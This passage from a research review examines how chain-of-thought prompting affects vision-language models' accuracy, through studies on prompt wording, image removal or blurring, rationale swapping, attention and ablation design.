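Wording can also affect which object a system picks out in an image. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026) used a detector called DETR to draw boxes around the people in a photo. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, then chose the box that best fitted a phrase. They tested six phrases, including "a person", "a human", "a pedestrian" and "a boy with a hat", on 263 photos with seven boxes each on average. In over 55% of the photos, CLIP did not choose the same box for all six phrases.

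That figure overstates the problem, because "a woman" and "a boy with a hat" should refer to different people. The fairest comparison is between "a person" and "a human", which led to different boxes in 17% of the photos. CLIP always chooses one box, so a tiny change in the scores can change the choice when two boxes score almost equally. Deka and colleagues did not measure whether the chosen boxes were correct, and their system writes no text, so the result shows only that near-synonyms can lead to different choices.

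Wording can matter even more for models that control robots. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) reports that one such model, tested on a simulated task from *LIBERO* with 50 attempts per phrase, succeeded 100% of the time when told to "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove". The difference is far too large to be chance, but it is one of the most extreme in the study, and a typical rewording would matter less.

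Some rewordings add information. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 medical images of unusual anatomy, such as hands with six fingers, and 100 of typical anatomy. Models tended to give the textbook answer regardless of what the image showed. When the prompt mentioned that rare variants were possible, accuracy on the unusual images rose by 4 to 14 points for every model in that comparison except GLM-4.5V, whose accuracy fell by 6. Changing the amount of reasoning in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved accuracy on the same images by only 1 to 4 points. Much of the gain from a CoT prompt that also tells the model what to look for may therefore come from the hint.

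### Using several wordings for each condition

A study that aims to measure the effect of CoT in general needs several wordings of both the direct prompt and the CoT prompt. It should report the spread within each group as well as the difference between the averages. Ismithdeen and colleagues published enough scores to illustrate this for two models on MMStar. The direct group below contains their baseline and four other prompts that ask for a letter in various formats. The CoT group contains their four reasoning prompts.

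| Model | Direct, five wordings: average and range (%) | CoT, four wordings: average and range (%) | Difference in averages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9 (51.0 to 57.8) | 63.8 (62.5 to 64.8) | +9.8 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.1 (63.3 to 68.5) | 64.5 (59.5 to 68.0) | −2.6 |

For GPT-4o, every CoT wording beat every direct wording, so a researcher would find a gain with any pair of wordings. For InternVL2.5-38B, the two ranges overlap, and a researcher could report a loss of 9.0 points or a gain of 4.7 depending on the pair. Its average loss of 2.6 points is therefore weak evidence about CoT in general, even though it is about the size of the losses that Kancheti and colleagues found on spatial questions.

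The range tends to widen as researchers add wordings, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. For the CoT prompts, it is 1.1 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 for InternVL2.5-38B. Both are rough estimates because they come from only four wordings, and a single bad prompt can largely determine them, as the prompt asking for two approaches does for InternVL2.5-38B.

Researchers should write the prompts before they see any scores, because choosing the best prompt afterward inflates the result. The direct and CoT prompts should give the same instruction about the form of the answer, so that they differ only in what they say about reasoning. For models like GPT-4o, it is useful to add a third group of prompts that leave room to write but do not ask for reasoning. Comparing this group with the direct group measures the effect of the room to write, and comparing it with the CoT group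 measures the effect of asking for reasoning. Researchers should also report how many replies in each group reached the token limit or contained no readable answer.

Testing several wordings in each group takes more computation but no new data. Four wordings in each of three groups would require 18,000 replies per model on MMStar, compared with 3,000 for a single pair of prompts. Until researchers do this more often, the best substitute is agreement between teams that used different prompts, such as the counting results from Jin and colleagues and from VisReason.

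## Experiments that alter the image or the reasoning text

Accuracy scores alone are not enough to determine why CoT helps or hurts. When CoT lowers accuracy, a common explanation is propagated misperception, in which the model misreads the image early and bases its reasoning on that error. Researchers have tested this and other explanations by changing one input, such as the image or the rationale, while keeping the model and the questions the same.

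### Removing or blurring the image

Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture in their thirteen spatial benchmarks with a plain gray image of the same size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then did no better than random guessing (38.8%), scoring 38.6% without CoT and 37.5% with it. Seven of the eight reasoning models built on it scored between 41% and 45%, probably because they had learned in training which answers tend to go with which questions. Vision-G1 scored highest, 5.9 points above the base model. With real images it beat the base model by only 0.6 points, and Kancheti and colleagues suspect that its performance rests partly on these learned associations.

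They then added the option "Cannot determine from the image" to every question and counted it as the right answer.

| Model | Gray image, original options (%) | Gray image, "Cannot determine" added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B without CoT | 38.59 | 76.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with CoT | 37.45 | 43.40 |
| VL-Rethinker | 41.26 | 47.73 |
| ThinkLite | 42.48 | 36.00 |
| ViGoRL | 43.18 | 30.95 |
| Vision-G1 | 44.46 | 25.28 |
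| TreeVGR | 41.91 | 11.35 |
| R1-Onevision | 28.10 | 11.22 |
| Vision-R1 | 41.15 | 7.29 |
| GThinker | 44.17 | 5.55 |

With CoT, the base model's score fell by 33 points. Four of the reasoning models picked the new option less often than random guessing would. One question was about where a cave lay in relation to some trees, but the gray image contained neither. ViGoRL wrote that the cave entrance appeared to be at the bottom of the image, gave coordinates for it, and answered "below", which is where caves usually are relative to trees.

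Some of these scores may be too low. Unless Kancheti and colleagues changed the judge for this test, it may have marked correct replies without an option letter as wrong, because it normally gives no credit for "Cannot determine". This matters most for ViGoRL, whose prompt tells it to pick an option even when unsure and to give that option's text. The standard prompt for OmniSpatial, one of the thirteen benchmarks, also forbids the reply "insufficient information". These details are unlikely to explain the whole 33-point drop in the base model, which was not told to guess on the other twelve benchmarks.

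The gray-image test is good evidence that CoT makes Qwen2.5-VL-7B more likely to answer when it gets a gray image instead of the real one. It is weaker evidence about ordinary questions with the real image, where CoT lowers the model's accuracy by only 3 points, because the test cannot show how much of that loss comes from invented details.

Jin and colleagues ran a milder version, covering the important part of each image with a mosaic. The reasoning models wrote more remarks doubting what they saw and more doubting their logic, but they rarely declined to answer. In one example, OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge images while it reasons, zoomed in on the covered area and concluded that it could not answer.

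Wu, Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on medical images from OmniMedVQA that they blurred by increasing amounts. Accuracy with CoT fell sharply as the blur increased, while direct answers declined more gradually and stayed fairly accurate even under severe blur. CoT also lost more accuracy than direct answering when the researchers removed the image or replaced it with a black one. They report these results only in charts. They conclude that CoT depends more on the image, and that direct answers hold up because the wording of the question is often enough to guess the answer.

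Refusals could also produce the steeper fall with CoT, because a reply that points out that the image is black scores zero, while a forced one-word guess is sometimes right. The fall would then partly reflect more honest replies. The gray-image test suggests the opposite tendency, but in a different model, and counting the refusals would show whether they explain the pattern. The blur test shows that CoT scores are more sensitive to image quality. A different experiment is needed to test whether misreading also causes the losses on clear images.

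### Supplying what the model should have seen

If misreading the image causes the loss in accuracy, giving the model a correct reading should help CoT more than it helps direct answering. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this on SLAKE, the only one of their benchmarks that marks the relevant region of each image. They added the region's coordinates to the prompt, along with a description of the image written by a model they call expert-level.

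| Model | Direct, without → with both aids (%) | CoT, without → with both aids (%) | CoT minus direct, without aids (points) | CoT minus direct, with both aids (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 → 84.35 | 66.16 → 84.45 | −5.75 | +0.10 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 → 85.11 | 68.71 → 85.29 | −5.28 | +0.18 |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 → 85.57 | 75.77 → 85.77 | −6.23 | +0.20 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 → 88.50 | 63.24 → 77.85 | −24.13 | −10.65 |

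The aids raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 18.3 points with CoT and by 12.4 points with direct answering. CoT gained 5 to 14 points more than direct answering in all four models, which is too consistent to be an accident. Wu, Yang and colleagues also say that the aids reverse the disadvantage of CoT in three models. This claim is weak because a lead of 0.1 to 0.2 points is one or two questions in a thousand, so the two prompts are tied.

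Even the larger gain with CoT could have more than one explanation. A good description of a scan may contain the answer to the question, and a model can then copy that answer under either prompt. That would explain why the six scores for the first three models all fall between 84.35% and 85.77%. The description might also supply the medical terms in the reference answers, which would help a CoT reply match them.

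The region coordinates are a cleaner test because they do not contain the answer. On their own, they raised InternVL3's accuracy by 7.0 points with CoT and 4.3 points with direct answering, which halved the gap between the two. For Lingshu, the gains were 7.0 and 2.1 points, and about four fifths of the gap disappeared. Telling a model where to look therefore seems to recover a good part of the accuracy lost with CoT. Incorrect regions and descriptions severely lowered CoT accuracy, so these models do use such text.

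Even with both aids, Hulu-Med was more than 10 points less accurate with chain-of-thought prompting than when it answered directly. Misreading the image can hardly explain the remaining gap, which fits better with the idea that Hulu-Med's training made it especially good at giving short answers.

### Swapping one rationale for another

Propagated misperception requires that the answer follow from the rationale. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa, in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, tested whether it does. They used GQA, a set of questions about everyday photos, and worked in four steps:

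1. The model receives a photo and a question and writes a rationale.
2. It receives the photo, the question and the rationale, and gives its answer.
3. The researchers repeat the second step with a rationale that the model wrote for a different photo and question.
4. They repeat both versions of the answering step without the photo.

The rationale was either ordinary text or a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the photo with their attributes and relations. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two sizes of Google's Gemma-3.

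| Input along with the question | 4B, text | 4B, scene graph | 12B, text | 12B, scene graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 40.00 | 40.00 | 45.34 | 45.34 |
| Photo and the right rationale | 41.08 | 44.54 | 41.76 | 44.50 |
| Photo and an unrelated rationale | 41.88 | 44.35 | 41.75 | 44.30 |
| Right rationale, no photo | 40.15 | 43.35 | 37.87 | 44.23 |
| Unrelated rationale, no photo | 7.40 | 19.05 | 16.21 | 10.25 |

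Replacing the rationale with an unrelated one never changed accuracy by more than 0.8 points when the models had the photo, but lowered it by 22 to 34 points when they didn't. So both models can answer from a rationale, but they hardly use its content when they also have the photo.

The 12-billion-parameter model lost 3.6 points with its own text rationale, and exactly as much with text about a different photo. Misreading the photo cannot be the cause, because the unrelated text contains no reading of it. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points with its own scene graph, and 4.4 with an unrelated one. The gain must therefore come from something other than better reasoning about objects, perhaps from the way extra text changes the form of the final answer. A paper that reported only the 4.5 points might well credit them to better reasoning.

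Two other models behaved differently. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.88% without any rationale, 46.69% with its own scene graph, 51.76% with an unrelated one, and 50.85% with one written by GPT-4. It lost about 9 points with the unrelated scene graph and 14 with its own, so the content of its own scene graph did further harm. LLaVA-NeXT-8B lost nearly the same amount with its own scene graph as with an unrelated one (4.8 and 4.3 points), and more with GPT-4's (7.4 points).

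The conclusion that models ignore rationales is therefore well supported for Gemma-3 and doubtful for Qwen2.5-VL. Yamaguchi and colleagues also do not count the items that were right in one condition and wrong in the other, so equal averages could hide changes in both directions. Their models received the rationale in a second prompt, whereas in ordinary CoT a model writes its reasoning and answer in one reply.

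### Making the answer depend on the rationale

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose a fix called rationale-enhanced decoding (RED), which needs no training. The model writes a rationale as usual. To choose each token of the answer, it then runs twice, once with the photo and the question and once with the rationale and the question. RED multiplies the two probabilities for each candidate token:

P(token) ∝ P(token | image, question) × P(token | rationale, question)^λ

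Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer the model has already written. The symbol ∝ means the products still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The number λ sets the weight of the rationale. The model appends the token with the highest result and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a fence is made of cement or aluminum. Gemma-3-12B's scene graph listed the material as aluminum, but the model still answered "metal". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the run with the photo gives "metal" a probability of 0.6 and "aluminum" 0.3, while the run with the rationale gives them 0.2 and 0.7. All other words share the remaining 0.1 in each run. With λ = 1, the two runs' probabilities are multiplied, so a word needs support from both to win. The products are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, which rescale to 35%, 62% and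 3%, so the model answers "aluminum".

With scene graphs on GQA, RED scored higher than direct answering for all four models, by 0.7 to 5.9 points. The gains rose to between 2.2 and 8.9 points with GPT-4's rationales, while unrelated rationales lowered accuracy to between 0.6 and 19.1 points below direct answering. Accuracy now depended on the quality of the rationale, as expected if a model uses it.

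The smaller gains are less impressive than they look. The researchers chose λ separately on validation data, using the model's own rationales, and a low λ keeps the answer close to what the model would have said directly. Large losses with those rationales were therefore unlikely. One gain is also suspiciously large. On SEED-I, a general multiple-choice benchmark, RED with text rationales raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 58.13% to 76.50%. The scoring program may often have rejected the format of the model's direct answers.

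### Attention during a long reply

When a model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how strongly that token influences the new one. Several teams have measured the image's share of attention as the reply grows. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), this share peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens on four benchmarks and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own text rose. Jin and colleagues saw the same shift in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking.

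Jin and colleagues also looked for the trend in the wording of the rationales. They divided each rationale into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark visual reflection, such as "Let me double-check the image", and verbal reflection, which questions the reasoning itself. Verbal reflection became more common up to the middle of the rationale and then declined, while visual reflection declined throughout.

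The teams disagree about what the decline means. Jin and colleagues see it as neglect of the picture. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* treats it as a sign that the model no longer needs all the image tokens, so a system can save computation by discarding some of them. The pattern may not be universal. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that smaller models attend to the image only occasionally while reasoning but strongly when writing the answer, and that models with this pattern tend to do worse with CoT. These are all observations of attention, so they cannot show whether a model would have answered better if it had attended to the image for longer.

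In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted the rationales of three open reasoning models at commas, periods and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose over the early part of the reasoning, leveled off and then declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks with many perception questions, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, a drop that almost canceled the earlier gain.

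Tian and colleagues also had GPT-5 classify the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1. It attributed 55% to perception errors and 33% to logical errors. They call an error recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any of the earlier stopping points. They put recoverable perception errors at 32.35%, but elsewhere say that most perception errors were recoverable. Both can be true only if the 32.35% is a share of all errors, which would be about three fifths of the perception errors.

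The measure counts errors as recoverable too readily, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. With four options and five stopping points, a model that guessed independently at each point would hit the right answer at least once in 76% of cases (1 − 0.75⁵). A model's early answers are not independent guesses, but some of the recoverable errors are surely luck. The measure also leaves out questions that a model got wrong early and right at the end. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence because it counts changes in both directions.

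Tian and colleagues inserted the image again at four points in the rationale to test whether fading attention causes the decline. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.5 points for VLAA-Thinker and 1.4 for Vision-R1. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" raised it by about 0.6 points for each model. Showing the image again seems to help a little, but gains this small do not support the paper's claim that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause holding back multimodal reasoning.

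Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* that where a model attends matters more than the total amount of attention. They used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photos, each with a box marking the relevant area. They divided the average attention per image token inside the box by the average over the whole image. If the box around a shop sign contains 20 of 1,000 image tokens, and those 20 receive 6% of the attention given to the image, the ratio is 0.003 / 0.001 = 3.

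In the seven models tested, the ratio was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. It was lower with a reasoning prompt than with a direct prompt, and highest with a prompt that guided the model toward the relevant region. Accuracy followed the same order. The researchers measured attention at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so the scattering cannot result from a long rationale drawing attention away from the image. The wording of the prompt seems to be enough to cause it.

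In most of the failures that Peng and colleagues examined, the model described the picture correctly but often focused on irrelevant parts of it. This explanation competes with propagated misperception, in which the description itself is wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the 55% of errors that GPT-5 attributed to perception, although the models, benchmarks and classification methods differ. At least part of the link between attention and accuracy is probably causal, because increasing the weight on the relevant regions during reasoning raised benchmark scores by 1 to 6 points. The rest could arise because hard questions cause both scattered attention and wrong answers.

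### Blocking access to the image

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked at what point a model can do without the image. They zeroed the attention from chosen positions to the image tokens and spread the weight over the remaining tokens, leaving everything the model had already computed in place. The drop in accuracy measures how much the model still needed direct access to the image. Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which is larger than most models in the experiments above.

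On counting questions about simple colored shapes, blocking the image from the start of the answer did not reduce the accuracy of direct answers, because the model had already extracted the information it needed while processing the question. Blocking did reduce the accuracy of CoT answers, by 24 to 28 points in one set of 50 images. The loss was about two thirds as large when blocking began at the 32nd token instead of the first, and small when it began at the 64th. The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the CoT instruction but forced the model to answer at once, so the instruction alone does not make the model need the image while answering. Direct and CoT answers differed in the same way on counting objects in real photos, where CoT was no more accurate than direct answering even without blocking.

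In a second experiment, Osaka and colleagues tested whether the model's need for the image depended on what it had already written. The model first learned which quarter of a picture contained, for example, the only red triangle. It then had to count the blue objects in that quarter, which required the colors of the two other objects there. The researchers blocked the image either just before the model wrote the first of these colors or just after it had written enough to determine the count. Accuracy fell by 16.7 points with the earlier block but did not fall with the later one.

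They then replaced the stored image data with data from a picture in which the relevant objects had other colors. Making the swap before the model had written the colors moved its answers toward the count in the new picture, but making it afterward had no visible effect. The model seems to answer from its own text once it has written down what it needs.

The before-and-after results come from one model and fewer than 100 artificial scenes. A model that has written the colors has also had more time to settle on an answer, so the writing itself may not be the reason it no longer needs the image. The text also doesn't carry everything the model uses from the image. When the researchers gave the model the same first 64 tokens of its reply and then blocked the image, it lost 6 points if it had seen the image while reading the question and 14 points if it had not.

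### Whether a model can ignore a rationale and still be misled

A model that ignores its rationale cannot be misled by it, so the Gemma-3 results and the propagated-misperception explanation cannot both hold for the same model and task. Experiments with other models have produced evidence for both. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, by Shi, Yang and colleagues, provides the best evidence that text can override the image. The researchers let models reason about an image, then replaced it with one that looks similar but differs in meaning. The 800 image pairs come from four benchmarks, three of them about mathematics. Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and ERNIE-VL overwhelmingly failed to notice the swap, and accuracy fell by up to 60%.

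This result probably differs from the one for Gemma-3 as much because of the text as because of the models. A rationale about a different photo and question rarely contains a possible answer to the current question, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it. After the image swap, the rationale still fits the question and leads to a definite answer, which is now wrong. A model that misreads an image also produces text that is relevant and plausible but mistaken. If so, the experiment with unrelated rationales shows that relevant text added little for Gemma-3, but it underestimates the harm a plausible error can do.

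The swap also affects how to interpret models' remarks about checking the image. Shi and colleagues asked whether phrases like "let me check the figure again" lead to real re-examination, and models that overlook a different picture are evidently not re-examining much. The decline in visual reflection that Jin and colleagues measured is a decline in such phrases, and the models may have done little actual checking throughout.

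Misperception does not always lead to a wrong answer, however. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) gave models 150 diagrams from intelligence tests, each with a reasoning question and a simpler question about what the diagram shows. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 41% of the reasoning questions correctly, and 29% of those correct answers, or about 18, still involved a perception error. Counting perception errors only among wrong answers therefore exaggerates their importance, and Tian and colleagues did not count them among Vision-R1's correct answers.

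The evidence that misperception propagates through the reasoning is strongest for medical images, where region coordinates narrowed the gap and false descriptions hurt accuracy. It is weak for Gemma-3 on everyday photos. A more direct test would change one visual claim in a model's own rationale, such as the number of blue objects, keep the image the same, and count how often the answer follows the changed claim. Wu, Yang and colleagues came close by supplying false descriptions, but they put them in the prompt, and models may trust such text more or less than their own.

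## Ablations that credit single parts of a reasoning prompt

To learn which part of a new prompting method produced a gain, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part and compare the scores. The comparison is informative only if nothing else changes. In three early studies of reasoning about images, other things also changed, so the gains are easy to misread.

### Explanations that came after the answer

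*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a benchmark of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from school science, about half of them with an image. Most questions come with a lecture on general background, such as the definition of a force, and an explanation of the answer. The researchers gave GPT-3 two worked examples before each test question. It scored 73.97% when the examples contained only answers and 75.17% when they also contained the lecture and explanation. Lu and colleagues credit this 1.20-point gain to CoT.

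Lu and colleagues reversed the usual order in their prompt, putting the explanation after the answer. Each example gives the answer, then the word "BECAUSE", then the lecture and explanation, and GPT-3 replied in the same order. GPT-3 had already answered when it began to explain, so only the longer examples in the prompt could have affected the answer. The 1.20-point gain, or 51 of the 4,241 test questions, is therefore the effect of showing a model explanations of other questions.

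The result also has little to do with vision. GPT-3 could not take images, so a separate program captioned each picture. The gain was 0.15 points on questions with an image (67.28% to 67.43%) and 2.51 points on questions with neither an image nor a text passage (77.42% to 79.93%). The second group makes up a third of the benchmark and contributed about 0.85 points of the 1.20-point overall gain.

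Lu and colleagues also tried other orders on 1,000 test questions.

| What GPT-3 wrote, in order | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer, lecture, explanation | 73.6 |
| Lecture, answer | 60.6 |
| Explanation, answer | 56.0 |
| Lecture, explanation, answer | 55.4 |
| Explanation, lecture, answer | 51.5 |

The orders that put the reasoning before the answer, as CoT usually does, scored 13 to 22 points lower. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to replies that stopped early or reached the token limit before the answer. That probably explains some of the loss, but it fits the numbers poorly. Lectures average 125 words and explanations 48, so writing the lecture first should have lowered accuracy more than writing the explanation first, but it lowered accuracy less.

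In another test, the researchers put the correct lecture or explanation for the test question into the prompt. The lecture alone left accuracy at 73.59%, about the same as with no lecture, while the explanation raised it to 94.03%. They treat this as an upper bound on what explanations could achieve, but the explanations often state the answer. One, for a question about whether two magnets attract or repel, ends with the statement that the magnets will attract each other. GPT-3 could score highly by copying such statements, so the 94.03% is weak evidence of how much good reasoning would help.

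### A rationale, a second model and visual features

Zhang and colleagues trained their small model, which has about 200 million parameters, on the same benchmark. They changed the procedure in several steps.

| Procedure | Image information | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | 81.63 |
| Rationale, then answer | None | 69.32 |
| Answer, then rationale | None | 69.68 |
| One model writes the rationale, another the answer | None | 78.57 |
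| One model writes the rationale, another the answer | Caption | 79.37 |
| One model writes the rationale, another the answer | Visual features | 85.31 |
| Answer only | Visual features | 82.62 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 12-point loss with a rationale to invented details that misled the model. But in their third row, accuracy fell by almost as much when the rationale came after the answer and so could not have affected it. Training is a likelier cause of most of the loss. The model had to learn to produce a long text in which the answer was only a few tokens, and it may have learned to answer less well.

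Splitting the work between two models recovered 9.25 points. The split gives the second model a rationale to read, but also its own weights and a much shorter text to learn to write. The two models still scored 3.06 points below answering directly, so the rationales did not help when neither model had access to the image.

Adding visual features to the two-model procedure raised accuracy by 6.74 points. Because the procedure stayed the same, this gain isolates the effect of visual features, but it does not measure the effect of reasoning. The best estimate for reasoning comes from comparing the one-model and two-model procedures when both use visual features. Accuracy rose from 82.62% to 85.31%, a gain of 2.69 points or about 114 questions, though this also includes the effect of training a second model.

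Four of the scores form a two-by-two design, in which each of two elements is either present or absent.

| | No image information (%) | Visual features (%) | Effect of visual features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 81.63 | 82.62 | +0.99 |
| Rationale and second model | 78.57 | 85.31 | +6.74 |
| Effect of rationale and second model (points) | −3.06 | +2.69 | |

The full method scores 3.68 points higher than the plain model, but the gain credited to each part depends on which is added first. Adding visual features first raises the score by 0.99 points, and then adding the rationale raises it by another 2.69. Adding the rationale first lowers the score by 3.06 points, and then adding visual features raises it by 6.74. Averaged over the two orders, adding visual features raises the score by 3.87 points and adding the rationale lowers it by 0.19.

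Zhang and colleagues instead use the usual form of ablation, removing one element at a time from the full method. Removing visual features lowers accuracy by 6.74 points, and removing the two-stage procedure lowers it by 2.69. These drops add up to 9.43 points, more than twice the total gain. The two elements work much better together than apart, so each removal also eliminates the benefit of combining them, and adding the drops counts that benefit twice.

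The researchers also examined 50 wrong answers from the version without visual features. They found invented details in 28 of the rationales (56%), and adding visual features corrected 17 of those 28 cases (60.7%). This supports the idea that access to the image improves rationales, but it probably exaggerates the effect, because the sample leaves out any right answers that became wrong with visual features.

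The gain also depends on the image encoder. Zhang and colleagues' full method scored between 82.86% and 84.27% with three alternatives to its original encoder. The lowest score is only 0.24 points above direct answering with the original encoder.

### Describing the picture before choosing

Wu and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their study of GPT-4V tests CoT prompting better than either of the ScienceQA studies. Their 19.5-point gain on Winoground combines two tasks. When the model chose between two captions for one image, asking for a description first raised the score from 69.25% to 75.25%, or 24 of 400 pairs. When it chose between two images for one caption, the score rose from 46.25% to 68.75%, or 90 pairs. Most of the combined gain therefore comes from questions with two images, where a description may help the model avoid confusing them.

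They then split the caption task into two turns. GPT-4V described the image in the first turn, and a model chose between the two captions in the second, either at once or after analyzing both. That model was either GPT-4, which saw only the description, or GPT-4V, which also saw the image.

| Model in the second turn | Answers at once (%) | Analyzes the options first (%) | Effect of analysis (points) |
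|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, description only | 72.25 | 78.75 | +6.50 |
| GPT-4V, description and image | 79.50 | 80.00 | +0.50 |

Written analysis added only two pairs out of 400 when GPT-4V had both the image and a description, which is no real difference. It added 26 when GPT-4 had only the description. The analysis may have helped GPT-4 draw out what the description implied, while GPT-4V could check the image instead. But the models differ too, so image access may not fully explain the gap.

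Wu and colleagues take GPT-4's 78.75% as evidence that the descriptions were accurate. But the descriptions are more than neutral accounts of the image, because the first prompt already shows both captions and asks for information relevant to choosing between them. In one example, one caption says that a mug holds more milk than coffee and the other says the reverse, and the description notes that the brown layer fills more than half of the mug. This nearly answers the question, so some of the reasoning credited to the second turn took place in the first.

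GPT-4V scored 4.25 points higher when asked for the description and the answer in separate turns than when asked for both at once (79.50% against 75.25%). The separate turn may leave the model freer to reconsider, or may just produce a clearer final answer, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

Wu and colleagues also report gains for two open models on the caption task. InstructBLIP rose from 17.50% to 31.50% and LLaVA from 25.00% to 33.50%. Random guessing scores 25%, because the model has to be right about both images in a pair. A model that always chooses the first caption gets half of the individual questions right but scores zero on pairs. InstructBLIP's initial score was below chance, which suggests a bias of this kind, and a prompt that only reduced the bias would raise the score without improving the model's understanding of the images.

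### What changes along with the element

Adding or removing a rationale can change the length of the text before the answer, the form of the reply, the number of times a model runs, and the information it receives. The table lists these changes for the comparisons in the three studies that come closest to measuring reasoning.

| Comparison | Gain (points) | Text before the answer | Model runs | Other changes |
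|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, GPT-3 with and without explanations in the examples | +1.20 | None in either | One in both | Longer prompt; more text after the answer |
| ScienceQA, small trained model with visual features | +2.69 | Rationale added | One to two | Second set of weights; training on human-written rationales |
| Winoground captions, one turn | +6.00 | Description added | One in both | Freer form of reply |
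| Winoground captions, GPT-4V in two turns | +10.25 | Description added | One to two | Separate reply for the answer |

Later studies have similar problems. *Visual Thoughts* (2025) compares four kinds of intermediate step, such as a written description or an additional image, with a baseline that has none. The model runs once in the baseline but twice in the other four conditions. The baseline prompt also tells the model not to describe the image while it reasons. Some of the gain may therefore come from the second run or from removing that restriction.

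An ablation can also change the training along with the element it tests. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) trained a model until its rationales shrank to a fixed template of about 10 tokens. Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.6% on benchmarks that mainly test perception and from 56.5% to 44.3% on those that mainly test reasoning. The difference fits the usual view that rationales help more with reasoning than with perception. But the researchers shortened the rationales by training for longer and no longer filtering out easy questions, and either change could have weakened the model's reasoning in other ways.

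*Chain of Thought Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Ge, Gan and colleagues, 2023) uses "chain" to mean three learned vectors that feed into one another, and the model writes no reasoning. Its average gain over an earlier method ranged from 0.26 to 1.27 points across five tasks. On the task with the largest average gain, two of the eleven datasets account for about four fifths of the total improvement. In a useful control, the same number of learned vectors with no links between them scored 75.10, against 77.15 for the chain, so the extra parameters alone do not explain the result. A version with five unlinked vectors scored 76.54, which reduces the chain's advantage to 0.61 points.

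### Control text

The best way to separate these effects is to replace the rationale with text that shares only some of its properties. Wei and colleagues did this with text questions in the original CoT paper. One version of their prompt asked only for an equation before the answer, which helped little on hard word problems. Another asked for a row of dots as long as the equation, to test whether extra computation was enough. A third put the chain of thought after the answer, to test whether the examples merely reminded the model of relevant knowledge. The last two scored about the same as ordinary prompting. Lu and colleagues later used almost the same design as the third and reported it as CoT.

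*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) tests whether the reasoning in the worked examples has to be valid. The researchers rewrote every example by hand so that its steps no longer led logically to the answer. These prompts kept more than 80% of the performance of ordinary CoT prompts. The test changes only the examples; the model still writes its own reasoning for the question at hand, and that reasoning may be correct. The result suggests that examples mainly teach a model what form its reply should take.

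Work on multimodal models supports the same conclusion. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding correct human-written rationales to the worked examples did not improve ordinary vision-language models' results on three benchmarks, including ScienceQA. The models mostly did best with no examples. This makes it less likely that Lu and colleagues' 1.20-point gain would carry over to models that receive the image.

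Training on flawed rationales gives similar results. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a text model trained on solutions with 70% of the digits corrupted still scored 62% on average, only 4.3% below the score with correct solutions. With every digit corrupted, the score fell to 2.7%. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps lowered the score far more than errors within the steps did. Shuffling is a useful control because it removes the order of the steps but keeps the words and the length.

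Filler text tests whether extra tokens alone help a model, since the model performs more computation with each one. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that a model can learn to use meaningless dots for this extra computation on some algorithmic tasks, but only with suitable training. More recent models seem to benefit from filler without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), adding filler after the question raised accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. Filler before the question did not help, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra tokens to work on a question it has already read.

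Filler can raise accuracy by itself, so it is not a neutral baseline. If a CoT prompt gains 35 points and filler of the same length gains 30, only 5 points are due to the rationale's content. The filler's structure can also matter. On simple addition, counting upward or reciting the alphabet scored roughly 10 points higher than the same symbols in scrambled order.

Asking for shorter or longer reasoning is a poor substitute for such controls because, as *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out, a prompt that changes the length of a rationale also changes its content.

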